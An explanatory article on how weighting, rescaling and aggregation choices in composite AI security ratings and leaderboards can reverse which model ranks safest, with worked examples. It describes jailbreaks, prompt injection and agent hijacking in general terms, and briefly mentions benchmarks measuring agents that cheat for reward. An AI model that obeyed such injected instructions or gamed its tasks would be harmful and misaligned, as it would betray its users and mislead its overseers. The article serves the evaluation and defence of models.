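# How weighting choices in aggregate AI security ratings change which model looks safest

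## What an aggregate security rating is and where judgment enters

An aggregate AI security rating is a single score, grade or rank that summarizes how well an AI model resists several kinds of attack. An attack is an attempt to make a language model, or a product that runs on one, do something its developer or user doesn't want, such as help with a weapon or forward somebody's private email to a stranger. Testers run many attacks, count the successes for each kind, and combine the counts. Statisticians call this sort of index a composite indicator. The best-known example is probably the Human Development Index, which merges health, education and income into one number per country.

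Combining the counts into one rating requires someone to decide how much a weakness against one kind of attack matters compared with a weakness against another. Two sensible people can decide this differently and therefore recommend different models.

### Attack success rate and resistance rate

The basic measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed against a model, so lower is safer. The resistance rate is the share that fail, so higher is safer. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded may be a person, a simple text-matching program or another language model.

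"Share of attacks" can be counted per attempt or per goal. Suppose a tester picks 50 goals (things the model ought to refuse) and tries each one four times, for 200 attempts. Twenty attempts succeed, spread across ten goals. The attack success rate is 10% per attempt and 20% per goal, so the resistance rate can correctly be reported as either 90% or 80% from the same transcripts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published attack success rates usually count the goals achieved rather than the tries that succeed, and that a per-goal rate depends heavily on how many tries each goal gets. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that chance is 98%.

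The number 392 comes from a real comparison. An earlier study had drawn 392 responses per goal for its own attack method, picked the most promising one, and reported a success rate of 89%. It gave a rival method one final response per goal and reported 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these numbers can't establish which method is better. They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and put them to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with no jailbreaking technique at all. Asking 50 times per request, at a setting that makes responses more random, gave a success rate of 83%. The study that wrote the requests had reported 31% for the same model with one response each. (The judges and settings differed, so not all of that gap is due to the retries.)

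### The main types of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Its most useful distinction is between attacks by the user and attacks by someone else. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user (NIST, 2025). A jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get around restrictions on what the model will output, typically its refusals. In a direct prompt injection, the user gives instructions that compete with more trusted ones, such as those the application's designer placed ahead of the conversation. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's support bot to ignore the shop's rules.

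Some direct attacks take a single message. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with requests that look harmless and works up to one the model would have refused at the outset.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, a document or an email. This can work because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so they may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. The victim is often the user, who only asked for a summary.

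An agent is software that calls a model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back to it. Agents are open to both direct and indirect attacks, which can do more harm here because the agent may run the attacker's code or send out private data, not just produce bad text. Dziemian (2026) describes a contest by the security firm Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models without the user noticing. Some attempts succeeded against every model.

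These attack types overlap. "Multi-turn" describes how an attack is delivered and "jailbreak" describes its purpose, so many attacks are both, and a planted web page can also contain a jailbreak. Testers who score attack types separately have already chosen boundaries between them, and other testers might choose different ones.

### Why the rates differ in kind

A model's failure rate can differ greatly between types of attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct prompt injections and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). (These are August figures; the next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the newer model as significantly more robust.) Each rate also depends on how good the attacks in that test were, and the two sets may not have been equally hard, so these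 figures don't establish that Sol was 75 times weaker against indirect injection.

The number of tries matters as much here as it did for jailbreaks. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every scenario had carried the same independent 17.8% risk per try, attacks would have succeeded in practically all of them well before the 200th attempt. They failed in about a fifth, so the scenarios must have varied a lot in difficulty, and neither rate can substitute for the other. Later models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude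 Opus 5 an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios.

The realistic number of tries depends on the attacker. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot can keep asking until the provider steps in, and needs to succeed only once. A model may read an instruction inside an email only once, but the attacker can send the same email to ten thousand people.

Attacks also differ in whom they harm and how badly. A successful jailbreak gives the user something the developer wanted to withhold, and any harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. A successful indirect injection tends to harm the user, because the attacker is after the user's files or messages. Within each type, the harm ranges from trivial to disastrous, but a success rate counts a rude poem and a working weapon recipe equally unless the tester weights them differently.

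A 5% rate against jailbreaks measures something different from a 5% rate against indirect injection, so combining them in an aggregate rating requires deciding how much each counts relative to the other.

### An example with two models

Two invented models are tested against jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. Each entry is either a resistance rate or a weighted average of resistance rates, so higher is safer.

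| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 98% | 90% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 70% | 84% |
| Average, weights 50/50 | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| Average, weights 80/20 | 92.4 | 88.8 |

With equal weights, Model B leads by three points. When jailbreaks get 80% of the weight, the same test results put Model A ahead by 3.6 points, with a score of 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4.

The crossover weight is the weight at which the two models' averages are equal. Model A is 8 points ahead on jailbreaks and 14 behind on injection, so with a weight *w* on jailbreaks, they tie when 8*w* = 14(1 − *w*), or *w* = 14/22, about 64%. Model B looks safer below this weight and Model A looks safer above it.

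Either set of weights could be reasonable, depending on how a company uses the model. A company running a public chatbot that reads no outside documents faces little risk from indirect injection, and might think even an 80/20 split gives it too much weight. A company whose assistant reads everyone's incoming mail would want indirect injection to carry most of the weight. Publishing one ranking for both companies is a problem because they need different weights.

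(If one model had the higher resistance rate on both types, no choice of positive weights could put it second. That situation is called dominance, and where it holds, an argument about weights is idle.)

One response is to publish only the separate rates. Statisticians who favor this approach for country indices object mainly that the weights are arbitrary. That objection is fair, but a buyer who has to choose one model will still weight the rates privately, probably without noticing. The stronger reason for caution is that a composite can hide a serious failing in one component. For example, readers can't tell from Model A's score of 92.4 that three in ten injections get through.

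### The steps of building a composite indicator

The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers ranking countries, but little of its method is specific to them. The method has ten steps, including studying the statistical structure of the data and presenting the results. A few of the steps largely determine what ranks first, and each of those involves a value judgment as well as a technical choice.

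The builder of a security rating first defines what to measure, ideally based on what is worth measuring rather than what data are available. This means deciding whose safety is at stake and from whom. Existing ratings already disagree here. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that deliberately leaves out contested harms such as bias and manipulation. The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones in a mean weighted towards refusals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead rates models by how much money an attacker would need to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A model could do well by one definition and badly by the other without either tester making a mistake.

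The rater next selects the tests. The OECD acknowledges that this step can be quite subjective, since there may be no single definitive set of indicators. Leaving out an attack type gives it a weight of zero. The choice depends heavily on which results are available, because developers publish different ones. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents up to May 2026 and found injection results for four settings from Anthropic, a single score for one setting from OpenAI, and none from Google. A rater who relies on published figures must then drop a developer, drop a test, or fill the gap with an estimate. The OECD treats such estimates as a separate step in its handbook and warns that they can lull people into believing the data are complete.

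**Normalization.** Components often have different units, such as dollars per jailbreak and percentages, so they must be rescaled before they can be averaged. Choosing a method means judging which differences should count as large. The handbook lists nine methods. The simplest replaces each result with a rank, which discards the size of each lead. At equal weights, the two invented models would then tie, with one first place and one second place each, even though Model B's lead on injection is larger than Model A's on jailbreaks. Another common method rescales each component so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Three models with resistance rates of 97%, 98% and 99% would then score 0, 0.5 and 1.

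**Weighting.** A builder can take weights from a statistical model, from experts who divide a budget of points among the components, or from opinion polls. The OECD holds that "weights are essentially value judgements" whatever the method. In a security rating, the judgment is about how bad one type of failure is compared with another, though a weight's formal meaning also depends on how the components are rescaled.

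Equal weighting is also a judgment, even though it looks neutral, because it treats every component as worth the same. Most composite indicators use it, and the OECD adds that it can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for the weights. The result also depends on how the builder divides up the components. Suppose the tester of Models A and B adds a second jailbreak test, and each model gets the same score on it as on the first. A plain average over the three tests now gives Model A 88.7 and Model B 88.0. Model A has overtaken Model B because jailbreaks now carry two thirds of the total weight, just past the crossover.

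The tester could average the two jailbreak tests first and then give each attack type half the weight, which puts Model B back in front. But if the two tests cover different weaknesses, perhaps each should have its own share. The OECD raises the same doubt about an index of firms' readiness for online business, in which the components for using the internet and having a website had a correlation of 0.88. A correlation that high may be a sign of double counting, but deciding whether it is requires considering what each component is for.

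**Aggregation.** The usual formula is a weighted average, which lets a good result on one component make up for a bad result on another, a property called compensability. Other formulas limit or prevent this. For instance, if each model is scored by its worst attack type, Model A gets 70 and Model B gets 84, and changing the weight on jailbreaks cannot put Model A ahead. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding whether good results can make up for every kind of failure.

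**Robustness check.** Finally, the builder recomputes the index using other reasonable choices of components, rescaling method, weights and formula. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the scores and ranks move, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices move them. Neither can fix a bad definition, and the OECD notes that a robust index isn't necessarily a sensible one. The builder must also judge which alternatives are reasonable. If any jailbreak weight from 40% to 60% is defensible, Model B ranks first throughout. If the range extends to 80%, each model has a rank interval, meaning its best and worst rank across the methods allowed, of first to second.

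## How published ratings combine their results

Most publishers of AI security ratings average their results, usually with equal weights. Others price jailbreaks in dollars, award grades, or adjust for each attack's severity and sophistication. Publishers usually give little explanation for their weights.

### Averages

The networking company Cisco uses one of the simplest rules for its LLM Security Leaderboard. As Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley describe it, the score gives equal weight to a model's resistance rates against single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Both rates are already percentages, so they need no rescaling. A score of 85 or more is rated Excellent, 70 to 84 Good, 50 to 69 Fair, and below 50 Poor. The stated reason for the equal split is that it gives a holistic view of a model's security. That explains why the score includes both rates, but not why they have equal weight, and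 the announcement reports no test of other splits.

Under this rule, a model that resisted 98% of single-turn attacks and 44% of multi-turn attacks would score 71. It would count as Good and finish one point ahead of a model that resisted 70% of both, even though 44% on its own falls in the Poor band. Whether the first model really is safer depends on how many attackers bother to send a second message. (Readers can at least spot the problem, because each entry on the leaderboard expands to show both rates, with breakdowns by technique and type of content.)

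The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, averages six tests of risky behavior into a Risk Index that runs from 0 to 100, where lower scores are safer. One of the six draws on a virology test, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. In a plain average of six, a model that does 30 points worse on virology can offset the loss by doing 6 points better on each of the other five, a tradeoff that someone worried mainly about engineered pandemics would not accept.

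EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* also weights its dimensions equally, scoring each from 0 to 100 and combining them into an overall grade. Ubicloud, a cloud company, first inverts attack success rates so that a higher score always means safer. It then averages the benchmarks within each of five dimensions, and finally averages the dimensions. This addresses the double-counting problem from the example of Models A and B, but a benchmark alone in its dimension carries 20% of the score, while one that shares a dimension with another carries 10%. One of the five dimensions is whether the model stays faithful to source material, so a fifth of the score has little to do with attackers.

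Artificial Analysis deliberately avoids equal weights in its Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The score counts answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. Refusals get more weight because nearly everyone condemns the harms the company chose to cover.

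How much more weight refusals get can decide the ranking. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, and another refuses 85% and answers 95%. In an ordinary weighted average, the first model ranks higher only if refusals carry more than about 71% of the weight. The type of mean matters too. With two thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would still score 67 in an ordinary average, but zero in a geometric or harmonic mean. The company's phrase "refusal-weighted mean" could describe any of these.

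The choice of harms may matter even more. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make their own models, helped write the risk taxonomy that accompanies the index, and industry partners identified the harms of most concern. The index covers areas such as offensive hacking, child safety and weapons. Artificial Analysis has left malicious tool calls for a later version, so they currently have a weight of zero. For a company that runs agents, this omission is probably a bigger problem than the exact balance between refusals and answers.

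### Whether a provider's filters count

Many providers use separate filters to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Rating publishers disagree about whether to rate the model alone or together with those filters.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without any separate safety classifier. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each. Someone who downloads a model can leave the classifier off, so only proprietary models get credit for one.

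Ubicloud does nearly the opposite and never credits a provider's input filter to the model. If the provider blocks a prompt before the model sees it, Ubicloud removes that prompt from the denominator and reports it separately. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful prompts, the provider blocks 60, and the model refuses 20 of the 40 that get through. The resistance rate is 80% if the blocked prompts count as failed attacks and 50% if they are dropped. The 40 prompts that got past the filter may be the hardest of the 100 for the model to refuse, in which case 50% understates how well it would resist the full set.

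The 80% figure is relevant to customers who will always use the model through that provider. Neither figure measures how the model does on all 100 prompts without the filter, which customers need to know if they want to run it somewhere else.

Cisco aims to test base models without guardrails. But Sambamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that some cloud providers apply filters that can't be switched off, so the leaderboard may compare unfiltered models with filtered ones.

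### Scores that adjust for severity and difficulty

F5, a network-security company, publishes two scores that originated at CalypsoAI, a security firm it now owns. The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) covers common jailbreaks and prompt injections. The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) covers multi-step attacks by autonomous agents. A higher score on either means a safer model.

CalypsoAI (2025) introduced CASI because a plain attack success rate treats all attacks as equal. If two models fail against the same share of attacks, but one fails against simple requests and the other only against elaborate ones, CASI is meant to rate the second model higher. It is based on how much damage a successful attack could do, how complex the attack is, and where the model's weakest point lies, including how much computing power an attacker needs to get through. ARS is based on the sophistication an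 attacker needs, how long the defenses last, and how much a failed attack reveals about them.

Neither that account nor F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gives the weights or the formula for either score. Readers therefore can't tell from them how many trivial failures equal one serious failure, which is what adjusting for severity is supposed to determine.

Security ratings should probably account for severity. The case for counting complexity is weaker, because an attack's complexity protects a model only while few people can carry the attack out. Once somebody automates it or posts it online, the next attacker can use it with almost no effort.

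These ratings can also favor less capable models. In September 2025, the small model GPT-5-nano got a CASI of 86.44, while the full-size GPT-5 got 82.34. CalypsoAI explained that smaller models often can't follow the logic of an advanced jailbreak, so the attack fails. The resistance to those attacks is real, but a buyer might not want a model that resists them because it is less capable. In the August 2026 ARS table, Microsoft's Phi4 ranked seventh despite averaging 4.9% on F5's performance benchmarks.

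F5 reports CASI and ARS separately, and different models can lead on each. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on CASI with 98.01. GPT-5.4 Mini led on ARS with 92.33 but ranked only seventh on CASI. Claude Fable 5 doesn't appear in the ARS table. It may have ranked below tenth, or F5 may not have tested it. The tables also don't always show the complete top ten. In its May 2026 commentary, F5 Labs gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a CASI of 98.15, enough for second place, but left it out of that month's table.

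The attacks used to calculate CASI also change from month to month. When CalypsoAI switched to a set of 10,000 prompts written entirely by AI agents in August 2025, the average score dropped by 12.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 92.37 in May 2026, 77.58 in June, 81.13 in July and 93.18 in August. F5 Labs described the June result as a decline and the July result as an improvement. Changes in the tests seem a more likely cause than changes in the model, because open-weight models like this one normally stay the same after release. Scores from different months probably shouldn't be compared, even if the ranking within each month is fair.

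F5 combines security with performance in a column called the risk-to-performance ratio (RTP). Despite its name, RTP appears to be a weighted average. Weighting the security score at 60% and the performance average at 40% reproduces all 20 RTP values in the August 2026 tables. For Claude Fable 5, that is 0.6 × 0.980 + 0.4 × 0.599 = 0.83. Including performance can reverse the order of two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 beats GPT-5.6 Terra on CASI by 97.40 to 90.56, but Terra beats Haiku on RTP by 0.73 to 0.68 because it does better on the performance benchmarks.

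### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures security in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They had experts put together another 500. In July 2026 they tested the attacks on four models, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

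One published rating counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. A model's score is the average cost of finding one by random search.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
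| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Because an attack counts if it succeeds in just one domain, a model can't make up for weak cyber safeguards with strong biological ones. The rule also treats a break in any of the five domains as equally bad. With the 75% threshold, an attack that works on 76% of requests in one domain counts in full, while one that works on 74% of requests in all five doesn't count at all. FAR.AI wanted to count only attacks that someone could reuse reliably, so some threshold makes sense, but a model with many attacks just below the threshold could look better than it is.

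The technical report defines the overall cost as the cost of an attack that works in at least one domain, and most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in only one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, instead describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as one that worked across every domain. Under the report's definition, $58 is the cost of getting help in at least one domain, not in all of them.

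The launch post also gives a cost of $24 for Grok in cyber alone, which is less than the overall figure for a jailbreak in any domain. Timm and colleagues explain that this is because the overall figure counts an attack that works in several domains only once. An attacker interested only in cyber presumably also pays for fewer test prompts.

The dollar figures in the table aren't all directly comparable, because those for Grok and Gemini are estimates and those for Claude and GPT are lower bounds. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, based on the type of 95% confidence interval the report uses for its counts. If the researchers had tried 10,000 attacks and still found nothing, the lower bound would have been higher without any change in the models. The test also can't show whether Claude or GPT is safer, because it found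 no universal jailbreak for either.

The prices developers charge for queries may also affect the estimates. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, but the estimated cost for Gemini is 4.8 times as high. The gap between those ratios could come partly from the correction Timm and colleagues make for redundant attacks and partly from query prices. If prices contribute, a developer could improve its score a little by raising them. The higher score would reflect a real increase in what attackers pay, but no improvement in safeguards.

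Timm and colleagues checked how robust FAR.AI's ranking is by estimating the cost in other ways, which changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models. This test was easy to pass because there were only four models, two of them unbroken and the other two almost a factor of five apart. Expert-guided attacks also gave the same order, which is more informative. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses more successfully.

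The choice of weights could change how two versions of Grok compare. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found a similar or greater number for Grok 4.5, and random search found more for it overall. Someone concerned mainly with biological weapons would conclude that the safeguards had improved, but someone who weights the five domains equally would conclude they hadn't.

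All these results concern fixed attacks. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive, and plan to cover them in later versions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might do much worse against those. FAR.AI says its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, and aren't a market price. Also, once someone has paid to find a universal jailbreak, everyone who reads about it gets it for free.

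### Grades relative to other models

MLCommons, an industry association, grades general-purpose chatbots with its AILuminate benchmark, which tests them with single prompts in 12 hazard categories. An ensemble of specialized language models judges whether each response violates the rules, and people check a small percentage of the responses. Each chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-tier scale from Poor to Excellent.

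The 12 hazards include indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, defamation and intellectual property. An overall grade depends on how much weight helping with a weapon gets relative to reproducing a copyrighted text. If the benchmark's designers didn't choose the weights, the number of prompts in each category would determine them. Ghosh and colleagues offer separate grades for the hazards partly because different deployments may face different ones.

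The grades compare a system with reference models, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists this relative measure of safety among the benchmark's limitations. Comparing a system with existing models avoids the need to say how many harmful responses are acceptable. But a chatbot could earn a good grade because the reference models are poor. MLCommons would also have to either update the reference models, which changes what old grades mean, or keep them, in which case most new models may eventually earn the top grade.

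MLCommons also warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the automated judge, and variation in a model's responses to the same prompt. Broad grades suit such uncertain data better than scores with two decimal places. But two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of a grade boundary, which makes a negligible difference look important.

### Separate results

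Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results separately for each benchmark. In early December 2026, it had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, with no overall score on its front page. The results also use different units, such as the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt for chemical and biological misuse, and the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete a task for reward hacking.

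Gray Swan leaves readers to weight chemical misuse against reward hacking, but it has already combined the results within each. Its chemical misuse figure covers both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, which Cisco reports separately, and its reward hacking figure is a mean over 25 scenarios. Using the chance of a break within one attempt rather than 100 is also a choice, and it suits some attackers better than others.

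A composite built from the tracker would have missing data. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, and the one on Gemini 4 Neon, published a day later, has eight. Anyone ranking the two overall would have to ignore half of Astra's results or guess Neon's missing ones.

### The dispute over publishing one number

The main argument for a single number is that many readers can't use anything else. Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for non-experts and the grades for each hazard for experts. A head of purchasing who has never heard of indirect prompt injection won't get much from 17 benchmarks, but is also the least likely to notice when the weights don't fit the company's needs. Non-experts may accept a good overall score without question, while an expert who sees a bad one can look up the cause.

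A single number also makes it harder for developers to cite only their most favorable result. With 17 separate tables, most large developers can find one in which they come first. FAR.AI hopes that public comparison will put pressure on developers that score poorly, and suggests that governments could require a minimum standard when they buy AI systems.

Developers can tune their models to a composite score. In July 2025, CalypsoAI reported that a well-publicized multi-turn attack had become much less effective, while two attacks developed by its own researchers still worked well. It suspected developers of "teaching to the test". Publishing separate results wouldn't prevent this, but it would make it easier to see which scores had improved. A government can also set a minimum standard without a composite by requiring models to meet a separate minimum score for every type of attack.

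People who prefer separate results argue that no one ranking can suit every use. CalypsoAI made a similar point about its own two scores, saying that the best model depends on the job. This is a strong objection to a single ranking for everyone, but a weaker one to a single number for a stated purpose, such as a rating for customer-service chatbots that read no outside documents, or to a website that lets readers set their own weights.

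Another argument is that a single measurement can put models in the wrong order. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study of closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) found that testing with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks ranked the models differently from testing with either alone. They conclude that a single-turn success rate may not be enough to base security decisions on. Both also worked on the announcement of Cisco's leaderboard, which averages the two rates and so is consistent with their objection to measuring only one type of attack.

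Another worry is that nobody knows how to weigh one quality against another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that improving one aspect of responsible AI can make another worse, for example when gains in safety reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. That is a reason to be modest about any set of weights. But buyers will still apply their own weights if a publisher sets none, and critics can at least dispute weights that are explicit.

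Publishing an overall score alongside its component results seems better than publishing either alone. Several publishers, including Cisco and MLCommons, already do this, so readers who dislike their weights can use others. An overall score is much harder to defend when readers can't see the component results. CalypsoAI told only users of its commercial product which attack types each model was vulnerable to, so everyone else had to accept its judgment about severity and complexity without knowing what that judgment was.

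The following table sets out the value judgment that each rule makes.

| Publisher | Combining rule | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sambamoorthy and colleagues, for Cisco | Half single-turn resistance, half multi-turn resistance | A point of resistance is worth the same against either, and strength against one makes up for weakness against the other |
| CAIS | Average of six risk tests | A point on any of the six tests matters equally |
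| Ubicloud | Averages within five dimensions, then an equal-weight average of the five | Faithfulness to sources matters as much as resistance to prompt injection, and a provider's input filter earns the model no credit |
| Artificial Analysis | Mean of refusals and harmless answers, weighted towards refusals | Helping with a grave harm is worse than refusing a harmless request, but enough helpfulness can make up for some harm |
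| F5 Labs | Scores adjusted for factors such as severity and attack difficulty, with no published weights on the leaderboard | Failing against a simple attack is worse than failing against a sophisticated one |
| Timm and colleagues, for FAR.AI | Average cost of finding an attack that works on over 75% of requests in at least one domain | A reliable break in any one domain is a failure, whichever domain it is, and strength elsewhere can't make up for it |
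| MLCommons | Five grades relative to reference models | Existing models are an acceptable yardstick for safety |
| Gray Swan | Separate results for each benchmark | Readers should decide how much each hazard matters |

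## Theory: rescaling and the meaning of a weight

A weight of 50% means little unless the reader knows what it multiplies. Cisco applies it directly to percentages, but a publisher who rescaled those percentages first could use the same weight and rank a different model first.

### What counts as an equal improvement

Let *p* be a model's attack success rate on one attack type, so lower is safer. The table lists six ways to prepare *p* before averaging. The last column shows whether a fall from 2% to 1% counts the same as a fall from 41% to 40% on the same attack type.

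| Method | Value that enters the average | Are the two falls worth the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averaging | *p* | Yes |
| Min-max | (*p* − lowest *p* of any model) / (highest *p* − lowest *p*) | Yes |
| z-score | (*p* − mean *p*) / standard deviation of *p* | Yes |
| Rank | 1 + number of models with a lower *p* | Depends on how many models each fall overtakes |
| Distance to a reference model | *p* / reference model's *p* | Yes |
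| Log-odds | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | No, the first is worth about 17 times as much |

The four methods marked "yes" differ in how much a point on one attack type counts compared with a point on another. Min-max divides by the range, so if models span 50 points on jailbreaks and 5 on injections, a point on injections counts ten times as much. A z-score divides by the standard deviation, which depends on every model instead of just the two extremes. The reference method divides by the reference model's rate, so a point counts most on the attack type that model resists best.

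A rank changes only when one model overtakes another. A fall from 2% to 1% might move a model past six others crowded near zero, while a fall from 41% to 40% might not move it past any. The mean win rate is a similar measure. It is the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), its advantage is that the scale of each metric and any outliers no longer affect the ranking. It also ignores how far one model leads another.

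On a log-odds scale, a drop from 41% to about 26% counts as much as a drop from 2% to 1%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports a similar gap in baseline rates of unsafe responses, with 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. A small reduction in the lower rate is worth over ten times as much in log-odds as the same percentage-point reduction in the higher one. Under jailbreaks, the rates for different hazards ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%, and the factor between those two extremes is 1.4. Choosing between raw rates and log-odds therefore matters most when some rates are close to zero.

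Log-odds are undefined when the attack success rate is exactly zero. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, so a rater would have to add something to the counts before calculating log-odds. Adding half a success and half a failure gives −5.6, and adding one of each gives −4.9. That gap is about as big as the benefit of reducing the attack success rate from 2% to 1%.

Whether cutting an attack's success rate from 2% to 1% is worth as much as cutting it from 41% to 40% depends on the attacker. If attackers make a fixed 100 attempts, either cut prevents one success on average. If an attacker gets ten independent tries and needs only one to work, the first cut lowers the chance that at least one works from 18% to 10%, while the second lowers it only from 99.5% to 99.4%. Log-odds fit this persistent attacker better than raw rates do, though only roughly.

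### How a third model reverses the order of two others

Another invented example uses two new models, again called A and B. Model A has attack success rates of 10% on the first attack type and 30% on the second, while model B has 20% and 22%. The leaderboard also includes a third model, C, and the publisher uses min-max rescaling with equal weights.

| Model C's rates | A's rescaled values | A's average | B's rescaled values | B's average | Safer of A and B |
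|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0, 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.20, 0 | 0.10 | B |
| 25%, 80% | 0, 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.67, 0 | 0.33 | A |

Only model C's scores change between the rows. C is worse than A and B on both attack types, so nobody would choose it, but it sets the top of each range. A is 10 points better than B on the first type, and B is 8 points better than A on the second. In the first row the ranges are 50 and 18 points, so A's advantage rescales to 10/50 = 0.20 and B's to 8/18 = 0.44. In the second row the ranges are 15 and 58 points, so the advantages become 10/15 = 0.67 and 8/58 = 0.14.

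Switching between the same two versions of Model C also reverses the order of A and B under z-scores, and under the reference method if C is the reference. A ranks ahead of B under both raw averages (20 versus 21) and log-odds, regardless of C's scores.

Ranks leave A and B tied here, but adding or removing a competitor can still change an order based on ranks. In an OECD example, seven indicators rank four countries, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. The countries total 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. When the last-placed country is removed and the points are recalculated, the other three finish in reverse order, with 6, 7 and 8. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives a similar example for mean win rate. One model scores 10, 10, 10 on three tests and another scores 12, 12, 8, so the second wins two of the three. Adding a model that scores 9,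 9, 9 produces a tie, and adding more models like it would put the first one ahead.

Decision theorists call this rank reversal. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, avoid it by fixing each component's minimum and maximum in advance, so that a new entrant can't change the other scores. They know of no general rule for choosing these bounds, and suggest asking experts and then checking how much the choice matters.

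The choice is easy for attack success rates because their natural bounds are 0% and 100%, and min-max rescaling with those bounds gives back the raw rates. The OECD also says that indicators already expressed on the same standard may not need normalizing, and that rescaling percentages can discard information. Raw rates seem like the right default for a security rating, unless the builder has a specific reason to think that equal reductions in attack success aren't equally valuable.

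The reference method has a further problem, which is that it can matter whether the publisher reports successes or failures. Fix the reference at 60% and 40%. Dividing attack success rates by the reference gives averages of 0.46 for A and 0.44 for B, so B is safer. Now use resistance rates instead, where the reference has 40% and 60%. A averages 1.71 and B averages 1.65, and higher is better, so A is safer. (The OECD shows the same thing with the weather. A country's index of temperature and humidity rises over time in Celsius and falls in Fahrenheit.)

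### A weight is a rate of exchange

Suppose a rating is *S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂. If *p*₁ rises by one point, *S* stays the same if *p*₂ falls by *w*₁/*w*₂ points. The ratio of the weights is therefore the rate at which *p*₁ and *p*₂ trade off. With weights of 80 and 20, a one-point rise on the first attack type offsets a four-point fall on the second.

People usually read weights as statements of importance rather than trade-off rates. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, complain that index builders know weights can't be used this way in a linear index, yet ask experts for them as if they could. For example, if an attack type has the same success rate against every model, it has no effect on the ranking, even with 90% of the weight. The attack may still matter enormously to users, and its weight may be the right trade-off rate.

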